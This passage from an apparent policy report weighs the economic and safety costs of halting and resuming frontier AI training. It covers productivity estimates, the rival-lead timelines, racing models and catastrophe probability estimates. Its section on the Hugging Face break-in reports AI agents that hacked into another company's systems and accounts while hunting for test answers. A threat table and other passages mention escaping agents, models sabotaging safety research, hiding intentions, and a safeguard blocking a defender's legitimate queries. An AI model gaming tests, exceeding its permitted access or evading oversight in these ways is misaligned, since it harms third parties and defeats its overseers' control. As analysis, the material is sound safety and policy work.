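| Penn Wharton, 2025 | Exposed tasks and cost savings, with gradual adoption | 1.5% by 2035 | $38 billion |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | As above | 3.1% over six years | $78 billion |
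| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Four-number formula, higher inputs | 6.8% over ten years | $170 billion |
| Filippucci and colleagues, upper end | Model of 65 industries | About 9% over ten years | $225 billion |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | As above | 13.4% over six years | $335 billion |

The highest figure is about twenty times the lowest. Acemoglu's estimate is now the lowest, although the modest scenario from 2026 is not far above it.

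All of these estimates overstate the loss from a real training halt, because existing models would continue to spread through the economy. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026), summarising a talk by the economist Nick Bloom, reports a survey of executives in which 91 per cent said AI had not affected their firm's productivity in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to add a total of 2.25 per cent to sales over the next three. Such firms could still gain a lot from existing models. If one developer's halt delayed only a tenth of AI's contribution, the loss would be between about $2 billion and $34 billion a month. The tenth is illustrative, and the true share would depend on how many developers stopped and how far ahead the halted model was.

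Forecasts of overall growth are just as far apart. In the survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by about 2.5 per cent a year, because businesses are slow to adopt new technology. If AI progressed very rapidly, which the economists thought 14 per cent likely by 2030, they expected growth of 3.5 per cent a year by 2050. Delaying that extra point of growth by a month would lower output by about 0.08 per cent, or $25 billion a year at the economy's current size, for as long as the faster growth lasted. At the high end, Cunningham lists a 2025 model from the research group Epoch in which growth reaches 30 per cent a year. At that rate, a month's delay would lower output by about 2 per cent, although the model's lead author does not expect such growth within ten years.

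National statistics do not yet settle whether AI is raising productivity. US productivity has grown by about 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, doubts that AI alone started this, since AI investment was still small at the time, and Carollo and colleagues agree that other factors probably explain the pickup. Firms may also be using their equipment more intensively. Adjusted for that, total factor productivity rose by only 0.07 per cent over the year to early 2026, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. By contrast, Imas concluded in March 2026, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, that revised figures were starting to show gains from AI. If the sceptics are right, several generations of models have had little visible effect on national output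 so far, and the loss from receiving the next one three months late would probably also be invisible for years.

Consumer surplus, the value that people get from a product beyond its price, includes benefits that output figures miss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked each of about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a hypothetical payment, set at random between $1 and $500. They calculated from the answers that the average user would want $124.50. The median was about $11, so a minority of users account for most of the value. People do not always do what they say in surveys. But 12 per cent refused even $500, so the true average could be higher.

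Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* updates the total to $183 billion a year for July 2026, or about $15 billion a month. Consumers would lose roughly that much each month if every AI tool disappeared, but a training halt causes a much smaller loss. The growth of the total is more relevant. It rose by $56 billion between July 2025 and March 2026, and about $31 billion of that came from higher value per user rather than from more users. If better models caused all of that $31 billion, each month of delay would leave consumers about $4 billion a year worse off until the trend caught up. This estimate may be too high, because value per user fell slightly between March and July, a period in which Anthropic launched Fable 5. People who used several AI tools also did not value them significantly more than people who used one, which suggests many users would switch easily and lose little if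 only one developer stopped.

Adding these consumer figures to the productivity figures would count some benefits twice, because nearly half of the people surveyed used AI for work.

### Does a halt stop safety research?

A common objection to pauses, made by a reader of the economist Robin Hanson's blog, is that "you can't learn while you're paused". This is partly true, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable models, and researchers cannot study it directly until somebody has trained one. Halting safe training delays that research too.

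But halting a training run also frees computing power, and the effect on safety research depends on where that power goes. In Gan's scenario, a company normally spends half of its computing power on making models more capable and 5 per cent on safety. If all of its computing power goes to serving customers during a pause, safety research slows to half its usual speed. If the freed half goes to safety research instead, that research runs at 2.16 times its usual speed. The gain is modest for eleven times the computing power because Gan assumes diminishing returns. He chose these numbers as an illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

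The extra research also has to be useful for later models. Gan starts from a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure he takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A year's pause with extra safety research cuts this to 15 per cent if everything learned on today's model applies to its successors, but only to about 31 per cent if half of that knowledge is lost. So the objection is strongest where more capable models differ most from the ones researchers can already study.

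OpenAI's September 2026 pause probably interrupted more safety research than its other pause that year, because it also covered evaluation and tool use. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, partly accepts the objection that pauses hinder safety research in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* It proposes that regulators approve some training runs so that researchers can learn from larger systems. This would help only if regulators could recognise a safe run, and if they could do that reliably, they would wrongly halt few runs anyway.

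If a narrow halt moves computing power to safety work, faster learning could offset part of H. A broad halt that leaves the chips idle or uses them all to serve customers would increase H.

### How a delay could become permanent

All of this assumes that the halt ends. The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that an AI pause might not end. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

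Barnett pointed out that some moratoriums end quickly, as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research did, while others become lasting bans, as with human cloning. How long a moratorium is intended to last is a poor guide to how long it will last. Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011 was meant to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country.

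Barnett expected an AI pause to be extended by default because nobody knows how to prove that a new model is safe. A model might hide its intentions even under close examination. He doubted that developers could supply proof within decades if the law demanded it. Waiting would also make it harder to resume training. Chips and methods would keep improving during the pause, so capabilities could jump as soon as it ended, and the prospect of that jump would be a reason to extend the pause again. People who wanted to stop AI for other reasons, such as to protect their jobs, would also have an existing ban to defend.

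Even a small chance that a halt will last for years greatly increases the expected loss. In the $100 billion example, a three-month delay costs $25 billion and a ten-year delay costs $864 billion. If keeping a halt for three more months created a 3 per cent chance that it would last ten years, the expected loss would double.

However, Barnett's range of 10 to 50 per cent concerns what society will do about AI in general, whereas a reviewer needs to know how much one more extension adds to the risk. The 2026 halts and the government's suspension of Fable 5 all ended within weeks, which is mildly reassuring. But OpenAI could end its own halts, while most of Barnett's examples are of government policy. Hanson makes a similar argument, and his classic case of a change that opponents blocked indefinitely is nuclear power. A reader objected that hundreds of reactors are running, and the reply was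 that the potential was vastly larger. That seems fair, since holding a technology to a fraction of its potential is still a lasting loss.

One remedy is an expiry date, after which the halt lapses unless somebody makes a case for renewing it. This shifts the burden of proof, but the German example suggests that an expiry date has little effect if renewal is easy. If the date is strict, dangerous work may resume because time has run out. Gan studies a rule under which no advance may be delayed by more than a year. If safety research goes slowly, the deadline arrives before the safeguards are ready, and the regulator has to give up either the deadline or the limit on risk.

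PauseAI rejects a time limit for that reason. It wants a pause to last until there is broad agreement that developers know how to build frontier AI safely. To address the worry about an endless pause, it proposes stating the conditions for resuming in advance. It would also restrict only the largest general models. Stating conditions helps if developers can meet them, but PauseAI's condition is that "provably safe AI" becomes possible, which Barnett thinks may never happen. OpenAI's conditions for ending its September pause demanded far less, but the company had a way to meet them.

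Scheduled reviews keep a halt from ending or continuing automatically, because someone has to decide each time. But a reviewer who looks only at the next three months sees a loss of about $25 billion at every meeting, and could approve forty extensions in a row without ever weighing the cost of a ten-year halt. Before each extension, the reviewer should therefore ask what new evidence will exist by the next meeting and who will produce it.

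## How much ground is gained by states and firms that do not halt?

If every developer stopped at once, the only harm from a wrongful halt would be the delay. When some carry on, they also close the gap with the halted developer, and pull ahead if the halt lasts long enough. Customers, researchers and investors may move to whichever developer has the better model.

How much of the ground gained by rivals belongs in the halt loss, H, depends on whose loss counts. A company that halts is hurt when its revenue moves to a rival, but its customers still have a model to use and the world loses little. A reviewer acting for the public should count the shift only where it matters who is ahead, for example if the new leader is less careful or a hostile state gains a military advantage.

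### How a lead runs out

Suppose a leader is six months ahead, meaning that its closest rival will match its current best model in six months. The leader halts on 1 January and returns to its previous pace when the halt ends. The rival continues at its usual pace.

If the leader halts for two months, it resumes on 1 March with four months of its lead left. If it halts for six months, it resumes on 1 July level with the rival. If it halts for a year, the rival overtakes it in July and is six months ahead by the following January. The leader then stays six months behind unless it can work faster than the rival.

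Each month of the halt uses up one month of the lead, but some months do much more harm than others. The leader still has the best model until July. After that, the rival sells something the leader can't match and has first use of any new military or cyber capability. H may therefore be little more than the loss from delay for a review period in the spring, but far higher for one in the autumn.

A reviewer will rarely know the exact length of the lead. Suppose it is equally likely to be any length from four to eight months, and reviews take place every two months. The rival can't overtake during the first two periods, but has a 50 per cent chance of doing so in each of the next two. So the third extension of the halt is much riskier than the first two, even if nothing about the halted model has changed.

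Even the early months of a halt use up some of the lead, leaving less for later halts. Gan's one-year limit on delay represents such a lead, and it applies at every stage of development because a rival could overtake at any level of capability. Under this limit, three four-month halts use up a one-year lead just as a single year-long halt would.

Some customers may also leave for a cheaper rival before it catches up, since those who don't need the strongest model have little reason to wait for the leader's next one. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on simulated cyberattacks, a long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese.

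### How long the leads are

Researchers usually measure a lead by finding how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's newest one. Epoch AI did this in May 2026 for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model's estimated score must be higher than that of the model it is catching. Epoch's previous estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

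The true gap may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models. The comparison is only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States, because some Chinese developers keep their strongest models closed.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares the two countries more directly. In July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, which implies a lag of six months. In May, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

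The lag also varies with the capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AISI in July, covers only cyberattack. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had found gaps of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so open models seem to be catching up on cyber, even though they are falling slightly further behind on Epoch's general measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

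A reviewer therefore needs the lag for the capability that caused the halt. AISI's figure is the most relevant for a cyber finding like the one on Astra, but it may not hold for the newest capabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI doesn't claim that open models will repeat them on the same schedule.

All these figures describe how followers did while the leaders were still training. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) also considers what would happen if the leaders stopped. It puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up after a US halt. Both figures are judgements rather than measurements.

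### Does halting the leader slow its followers?

The year is longer than the lead because the AI Futures Project expects a US halt to slow China too. Chinese developers would have less to copy if American companies stopped making progress. They distil American models, which means training their own models on the stronger models' outputs. They also use algorithms discovered in the United States and could steal more.

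With a lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, the follower moves at half its usual pace during the halt. That changes the timeline a lot:

| Length of halt | Rival keeps its usual pace | Rival slows to half its usual pace |
|---|---|---|
| **Two months** | Leader ahead by four months | Leader ahead by five months |
| **Six months** | Level | Leader ahead by three months |
| **Twelve months** | Rival ahead by six months | Level |

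The evidence for such a large slowdown is mostly indirect. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, accuses Chinese companies of large-scale distillation and of evading export controls on chips. It cites a projection that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. A country that makes so few chips and still stays within months of the leaders is probably getting help. But good researchers, efficient methods and foreign chips could explain much of how China keeps up, and none of this shows how fast Chinese companies would progress without models to copy. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it sells the models it says others are copying.

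The slowdown might come too late to help with a short halt. Existing models stay on sale during a halt on training, so a follower six months behind can keep distilling them. Copying would become less useful mainly as the follower caught up and had to make new discoveries itself. If so, the leader would lose close to two months of its lead in a two-month halt, and the result of a twelve-month halt would fall somewhere between the two columns. The leader could restrict access to its strongest models, but its users would lose them too.

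Theft is another reason to doubt that resuming training protects a lead. The AI Futures Project thinks US companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state. If so, China might steal a model trained at full speed soon after it was finished. Slowing capability work while rapidly improving security could leave the United States further ahead than racing would. This depends on companies using the time for security, and on the improvements working against an attacker with a government's resources.

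### One firm, one country or every major state

A company's lead over its domestic rivals is usually much smaller than its country's lead over foreign rivals. In Epoch's data from May, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 156.2, with uncertainty ranges that overlapped almost completely. Any of the three companies could have lost its position by halting for a few months. The public would have lost much less, because the other two models would still have been available and the national lead would hardly have changed.

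The greater public concern is which companies halt, because if only careful developers do, leadership passes to less careful ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommends that any early measures avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries. A voluntary halt by one cautious firm creates this disadvantage unless its rivals also halt.

A national halt treats domestic companies alike. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI research. The AI Futures Project then offered four options for pacing such research within the United States. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Another would require them to devote perhaps 70 per cent of their computing power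 to customers and 25 per cent to safety research, and to publish the safety work so that nobody could profit from disguising capability research as safety. A third would let them use AI in their own research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier.

In principle, the group's preferred option is a limit on risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Outside assessors with the access of an employee would judge whether each company was within that limit. This would avoid some wrongful halts by letting safe work continue, but it relies on estimates that a company could pressure the assessors to lower or a government could misuse.

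The group also supplied Gan's illustrative starting figure of a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. It supposes that, with the risk limit in place, the United States could cut this to about 40 per cent while staying ahead of China. It thinks that pacing within one country can gain a year or so at most, and the timing matters because the country can use that year only once. The group is confident that slowing down aggressively is right once AI can fully automate software engineering, for which its members' median forecasts range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to slow down now.

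If China were about to overtake the United States, the United States could limit H by speeding up again, provided that officials noticed in time. Suppose their information about the rival is two months old and new training takes two months to produce a better model. A leader with a six-month lead, facing a rival that keeps its pace, would then have to restart within two months of halting to avoid being overtaken. IFP recommends that intelligence agencies get better at tracking foreign AI development, which would give officials more recent information.

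When all major states halt and keep to the agreement, no large rival gains ground, which removes most of the competitive part of H. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could buy years and possibly decades. It would take longer to arrange, and each side would want proof that the other had no secret data centres. Without preparation, countries might have to switch off most of their AI chips to prove this, which would increase the losses from the halt. Unused computing power would also pile up and worsen the sudden jump in capabilities that Barnett expected at the end of a pause, which could make the restart more dangerous.

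### What racing models show

A lead also affects how carefully a developer works after it resumes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus *s* wins the race. It then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

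Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the second team accepts defeat, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To win, it would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and it could then expect roughly *s* − Δ. It gains from cutting safety only if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e* without tempting its rival to take the extra risk.

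With *e* at 1, a lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.6 and leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If a halt cut the lead to 0.4, the chance of disaster would rise to 60 per cent. With *e* at 0.5, the same halt would raise the chance only from zero to 20 per cent. This is a reason to count a shrinking lead as a loss even before anyone overtakes the leader. But the model contains no halts, so it leaves out anything the leader learns about safety during one, and its units cannot be converted into months.

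In the same model, more competitors usually mean more danger. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, *e* is 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. If every team knows every team's capability, these figures rise to 67 and 83 per cent. Good estimates of the lead therefore have a drawback in deciding on a halt: they help the reviewer but may also encourage rivals to take risks.

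*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result about competition. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people across a wide range of mental work. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026).

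In their model, if one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, so the rival in the timeline would not keep its usual pace. But a company that can end its own halt whenever it likes will find it hard to make such a commitment credible. There is little evidence of the effect so far. OpenAI cut off internet access soon after Anthropic restricted it, but OpenAI's September incident could explain that just as well.

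*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why the size of the possible catastrophe may not deter anyone from racing. In a simple version of the argument, a firm gains *V* from coming first and *W* from coming second, and it loses *D* in a catastrophe that has probability *p* whoever wins. Racing is worth *V* − *pD* and holding back is worth *W* − *pD*. The difference is *V* − *W*, so the size of *D* does not affect the firm's choice.

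The argument for racing works only if holding back leaves the probability of catastrophe almost unchanged. If a halt lowers that probability from *p* to *p*′, racing adds (*p* − *p*′)*D* in expected harm, where *D* is the harm from a catastrophe, and a large enough *D* will outweigh the benefit of being first.

### Harm that a rival would cause anyway

The resumption loss, R, covers only the harm that resuming adds. Suppose the leading developer's dangerous training run has a 10 per cent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and a rival has an independent 30 per cent chance of causing the same one whatever the leader does. The chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent if the leader stays halted and 37 per cent if it resumes, because the chance that both developers avoid it is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Resuming adds seven percentage points instead of ten, so R is 30 per cent lower than it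 would be without the rival.

A less careful rival therefore lowers R, because some of the harm would happen anyway, and raises H, because the world is worse off if that rival takes the lead. Both changes raise the break-even probability, so the reviewer could lift the halt on weaker evidence. But R falls only in proportion to the chance that the rival would cause the catastrophe, so that chance would have to be 90 per cent to cut R to a tenth.

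The discount should often be even smaller. It applies to a catastrophe that can happen only once, whereas the damage from separate cyberattacks adds up. A rival's harm may also come later, and AISI describes the months between when a capability appears in closed models and when it spreads to open ones as time for defenders to prepare. If the leader resumes and the rival copies or steals the result, the leader has helped cause the rival's harm, so a reviewer can't subtract that harm from R as though it would have happened anyway.

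Some evidence suggests that the closest foreign rivals are less careful. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, and that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. Recent open models refused AISI's testers only occasionally, and the testers got past those refusals by asking again. According to Anthropic's paper, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. But these findings mostly concern misuse of released models and openness about testing, so they provide little evidence about whether training in China is more dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also belonged to an American company, OpenAI.

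### Rivals as an excuse

A rival is nearly always a few months behind, whether or not the halted model is safe, so a developer or a government can cite rivals as a reason against any halt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, presents the arms race as the standard reply to people who ask why companies don't stop until AI is safe.

If racing alone has negative expected value, a side that trusted its rival to stop would also want to stop, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that firms in a large enough market could be racing even though racing alone has negative expected value. If so, an agreement that each side can check would serve them better than resuming training.

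People who cite rivals as a reason not to halt also tend to assume that whoever falls behind has lost for good. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this because AGI would bring several independent risks, many of which the winner would still face after building a system that did what the winner wanted. Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead, but it also warns that the word "race" can falsely suggest a finish line. If a developer can recover from second place, H rises less steeply once the lead is gone. However, Anthropic also argues that an advantage in computing power compounds as AI does more of the research. If so, even a short period in front could grow into a lasting lead. Whether a developer can recover a lost lead probably matters more to H than whether the current gap is four months or eight.

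The source of such an argument also matters. Anthropic's paper cites the threat from China in support of export controls and action against distillation, both of which would protect Anthropic's own business. The argument could still be right, but a reviewer should ask which rival is meant, how far behind it is in the relevant capability, and what would stop it from copying the resumed work. Under its own rule, OpenAI must already obtain rigorous confirmation of this kind before lowering its requirements in response to a rival.

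If China is four to eight months behind, as existing estimates suggest, a two-month halt across the United States should not give it the lead. An American company that halted for two months might lose first place among its domestic competitors, but its shareholders would bear most of that loss.

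## What is lost when dangerous training resumes?

The harm from wrongly resuming dangerous training can range from a few weeks of repairs to the permanent loss of human control over AI. The resumption loss, R, is the average harm across these outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. It includes only harm that keeping the halt would have prevented, so it excludes harm that a rival would have caused anyway.

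Existing models also pose some danger whether or not training resumes. Gan separates the risk of having a model in use, which builds up month by month, from the risk of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. R covers what the new model might do while the developer trains and tests it, and what might happen once customers or thieves have it.

| | During training and testing | After release or theft |
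|---|---|---|
| **Contained incident** | An agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company, which recovers. | A criminal uses the model to break into a company, which recovers. |
| **Large cyber or biological harm** | An escaped agent damages systems that many organisations rely on. | Attackers use the model to disable infrastructure, or to design and make a dangerous pathogen. |
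| **Irreversible loss of control** | The model sabotages safety research, or trains its successor to share its own aims. | People hand over more and more decisions to AI and can't take them back. |

Harm during training usually requires the model to do something its developer did not intend. After release, people can also misuse it. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a stolen copy or monitor its use, and halting training again would not affect that copy.

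### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in was contained but serious for the companies involved. OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents got into Hugging Face's production database while looking for the answers to a test. The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*, published before OpenAI came forward, reported that the intrusion exposed internal datasets and service credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but did not yet know whether the intruder had taken customers' data. The agents also got into four accounts on other services. They relayed traffic through one, stored data in another, and only read the contents of the other two.

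Much of the known burden was cleanup. Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what had happened. It first tried a commercial model, but the model's safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the queries. It then used GLM-5.2 on its own servers. OpenAI hired outside security advisers and shut down the unreleased model involved in the incident. OpenAI's statement gives no figure for the damage.

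The harm stayed small partly because the agents were, in OpenAI's description, "hyperfocused" on solving the test. An intruder with the same access and a different aim might have tried to alter models that many people download, and the damage could have spread to those users. So the outcome is weak evidence that the next break-in would be equally mild.

Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI's security team also noticed unusual activity, but the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The unreleased model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell, so a safety review before public release would not have covered it.

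### Pandemics and large cyberattacks

Covid-19 gives a rough scale for a biological disaster, but estimates of its cost depend heavily on the method. The economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that the pandemic killed 1.3 million people in the United States and that the country lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people cut back their economic activity. In a $30 trillion economy, that would be nearly $1.2 trillion. This method counts the output people gave up, largely to avoid infection, and puts no value on the deaths.

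To include deaths, economists use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of dying, the group would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use values of about $10 million or more. At that rate, the American deaths from Covid-19 come to $13 trillion. But this treats every victim as an average American, when most were older and had fewer years left.

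A related method estimates willingness to pay, the share of income that people would give up to avoid a threat entirely. In 2020, Jones and two colleagues found that Americans should be willing to give up 28 per cent of a year's GDP to avoid Covid-19, assuming that it would kill 0.44 per cent of the population. In a $30 trillion economy, that is $8.4 trillion.

A pathogen made with AI's help could be milder than Covid-19 or much worse. Somebody would still have to make and release it, so resuming training would only raise the probability of such a pandemic. R includes that increase in probability multiplied by the pandemic's cost.

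OpenAI's policy sets the threshold for severe harm from a cyberattack at hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The company chose that threshold, and it is not an estimate of what an attack would cost. One way to judge the scale is to multiply the output of the affected businesses by the time they can't work. An attack that stopped a tenth of the US economy for a month would cost about $250 billion, less whatever work firms made up afterwards. Few attacks could do that much damage through lost work alone. If hospitals or power supplies failed, deaths would add about $100 billion for every 10,000 people killed.

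### Paying to avoid extinction

Jones applies the same reasoning to human extinction. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than the US economy produces per person in a year, roughly $85,000. The amount can exceed a year's income because a person who dies loses the rest of their life, perhaps 40 years or more.

How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and efforts to reduce a one-time risk of extinction. If they spend a share *s* on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

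*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, *δ* is the risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Average consumption in the United States is about $56,000 a year, so *V* is about 180 for a life valued at $10 million. With *η* at 0.01 and *δ* at 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.018, and people should spend about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

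Jones picked cautious values for that example. His main case has a 1 per cent risk over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk to 0.67 per cent. Because these inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. These figures do not include any value for future generations. Adding one future generation as large as the present one, and valuing each of its lives at twice as much, raises the main case to 29.5 per cent.

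In a third of the simulations, however, people should spend nothing, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Similarly, there is little point in a halt that doesn't change the chance of extinction, however bad extinction would be.

If a halt reduces the risk, it looks cheap compared with what might be worth spending to reduce it. The delay in the earlier example costs $25 billion every three months, or about 0.3 per cent of US output, whereas spending at least 1 per cent was worthwhile in 65 per cent of Jones's simulations. This comparison assumes that a halt reduces risk about as much as spending the same amount of money would.

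### How much risk is a boom worth?

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, an informal term for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, usually human extinction, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) compare the risk with the possible benefits of AI. They imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity and must choose between two futures. In the first, AI does not take over major decisions, and the economy grows by 1.75 per cent a year. In the second, AI takes them over and the economy might grow by 30 per cent a year, but there is a probability *p* that everyone dies at once.

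If *W*₀ is total welfare in the slow future and *W*₁ is total welfare in the fast future when all goes well, the gamble is worth (1 − *p*) × *W*₁. The planner will accept it if *p* is below 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁.

The result depends mostly on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When it is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When it is above 1, welfare approaches a ceiling. People near the ceiling gain little from even an enormous boom but would lose everything by dying.

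How near they are depends on how far above subsistence they live, and here the published results rest on an odd assumption. They correspond to people consuming about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive. Someone who spends $50,000 a year and could survive on $1,000 consumes 50 times the minimum. Putting 50 into the same formula gives much higher tolerable risks:

| Risk aversion | Highest tolerable risk, as published | With consumption at 50 times subsistence |
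|---|---|---|
| **1** | 45% | 68% |
| **1.5** | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| **2** | 0.001% | 1.1% |

All these figures use a discount rate of 3 per cent. Risk aversion still matters a great deal in the right-hand column, but the planner no longer rejects almost all risk. Growiec and Prettner prefer a risk-aversion value of 1.5, in line with most estimates of how individuals behave. They caution that individuals' choices may be a poor guide to how much risk humanity should take. They also suspect that the few political and company leaders who will probably make the decision are unusually willing to take risks.

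The table compares having AI with never having it, but a halt only delays it. Suppose a three-month delay would eliminate the risk, and the 30 per cent growth would then begin. Even with risk aversion at 1 and the published starting point, the planner should accept the delay if the risk is above about 0.34 per cent. So a planner who would accept a 45 per cent risk rather than never have AI should still wait three months to eliminate a 1 per cent risk.

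### How likely is a catastrophe?

Estimates of the probability range from almost zero to almost one. Growiec and Prettner give many of them, taking the individual guesses from PauseAI's list. Jones cites a survey of researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024.

| Who | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Yann LeCun, AI researcher** | AI catastrophe | Under 0.01% |
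| **Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records** | AI catastrophe | 0.38% |
| **Metaculus, a forecasting site** | AI's share of the risk of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% |
| **More than 2,500 published AI researchers** | Existential risk from AI | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the question; mean above 10% |
| **Toby Ord, philosopher** | AI's share of the risk of human extinction by 2100 | About 10% |
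| **Dario Amodei, Anthropic** | AI catastrophe | 10–25% |
| **Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher** | AI catastrophe | 50% |
| **AI Futures Project** | Irreversible AI takeover during a full-speed takeoff | 75% |
| **Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety writer** | AI catastrophe | Over 95% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The AI Futures Project's 75 per cent assumes that AI has fully automated software engineering and then progresses at full speed for 18 months, until it outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental work. Someone who doubts that such a takeoff will happen could accept that figure and still think catastrophe unlikely. The group also says that it is highly uncertain and offers the number "for the sake of example". Gan's results start from the same number, so they are at least as uncertain.

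The more basic objection is that all of these are judgements, not measurements. Growiec and Prettner make no estimate of their own, because there are no precedents or even close analogies to learn from, but they show how one can be built from several smaller guesses. For a catastrophe to happen, AI would have to become able to do all economically valuable work and then take over major decisions. It would also have to have the wrong goals, or start with the right ones and later resist correction. Someone with no idea about any of these four questions might answer 50 per cent to each, which gives a 19 per cent chance of catastrophe, but the same person might say 50 per cent if asked only about catastrophe itself. The number therefore depends partly on how a person divides up the problem.

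Incentives can distort the estimates too. Forecasters on Metaculus lose nothing by predicting survival, since no one will be left to score their forecasts if they are wrong. A reviewer who dismisses high estimates as guesswork can't rely on low ones either, because LeCun has no more data on AI takeovers than Yudkowsky does.

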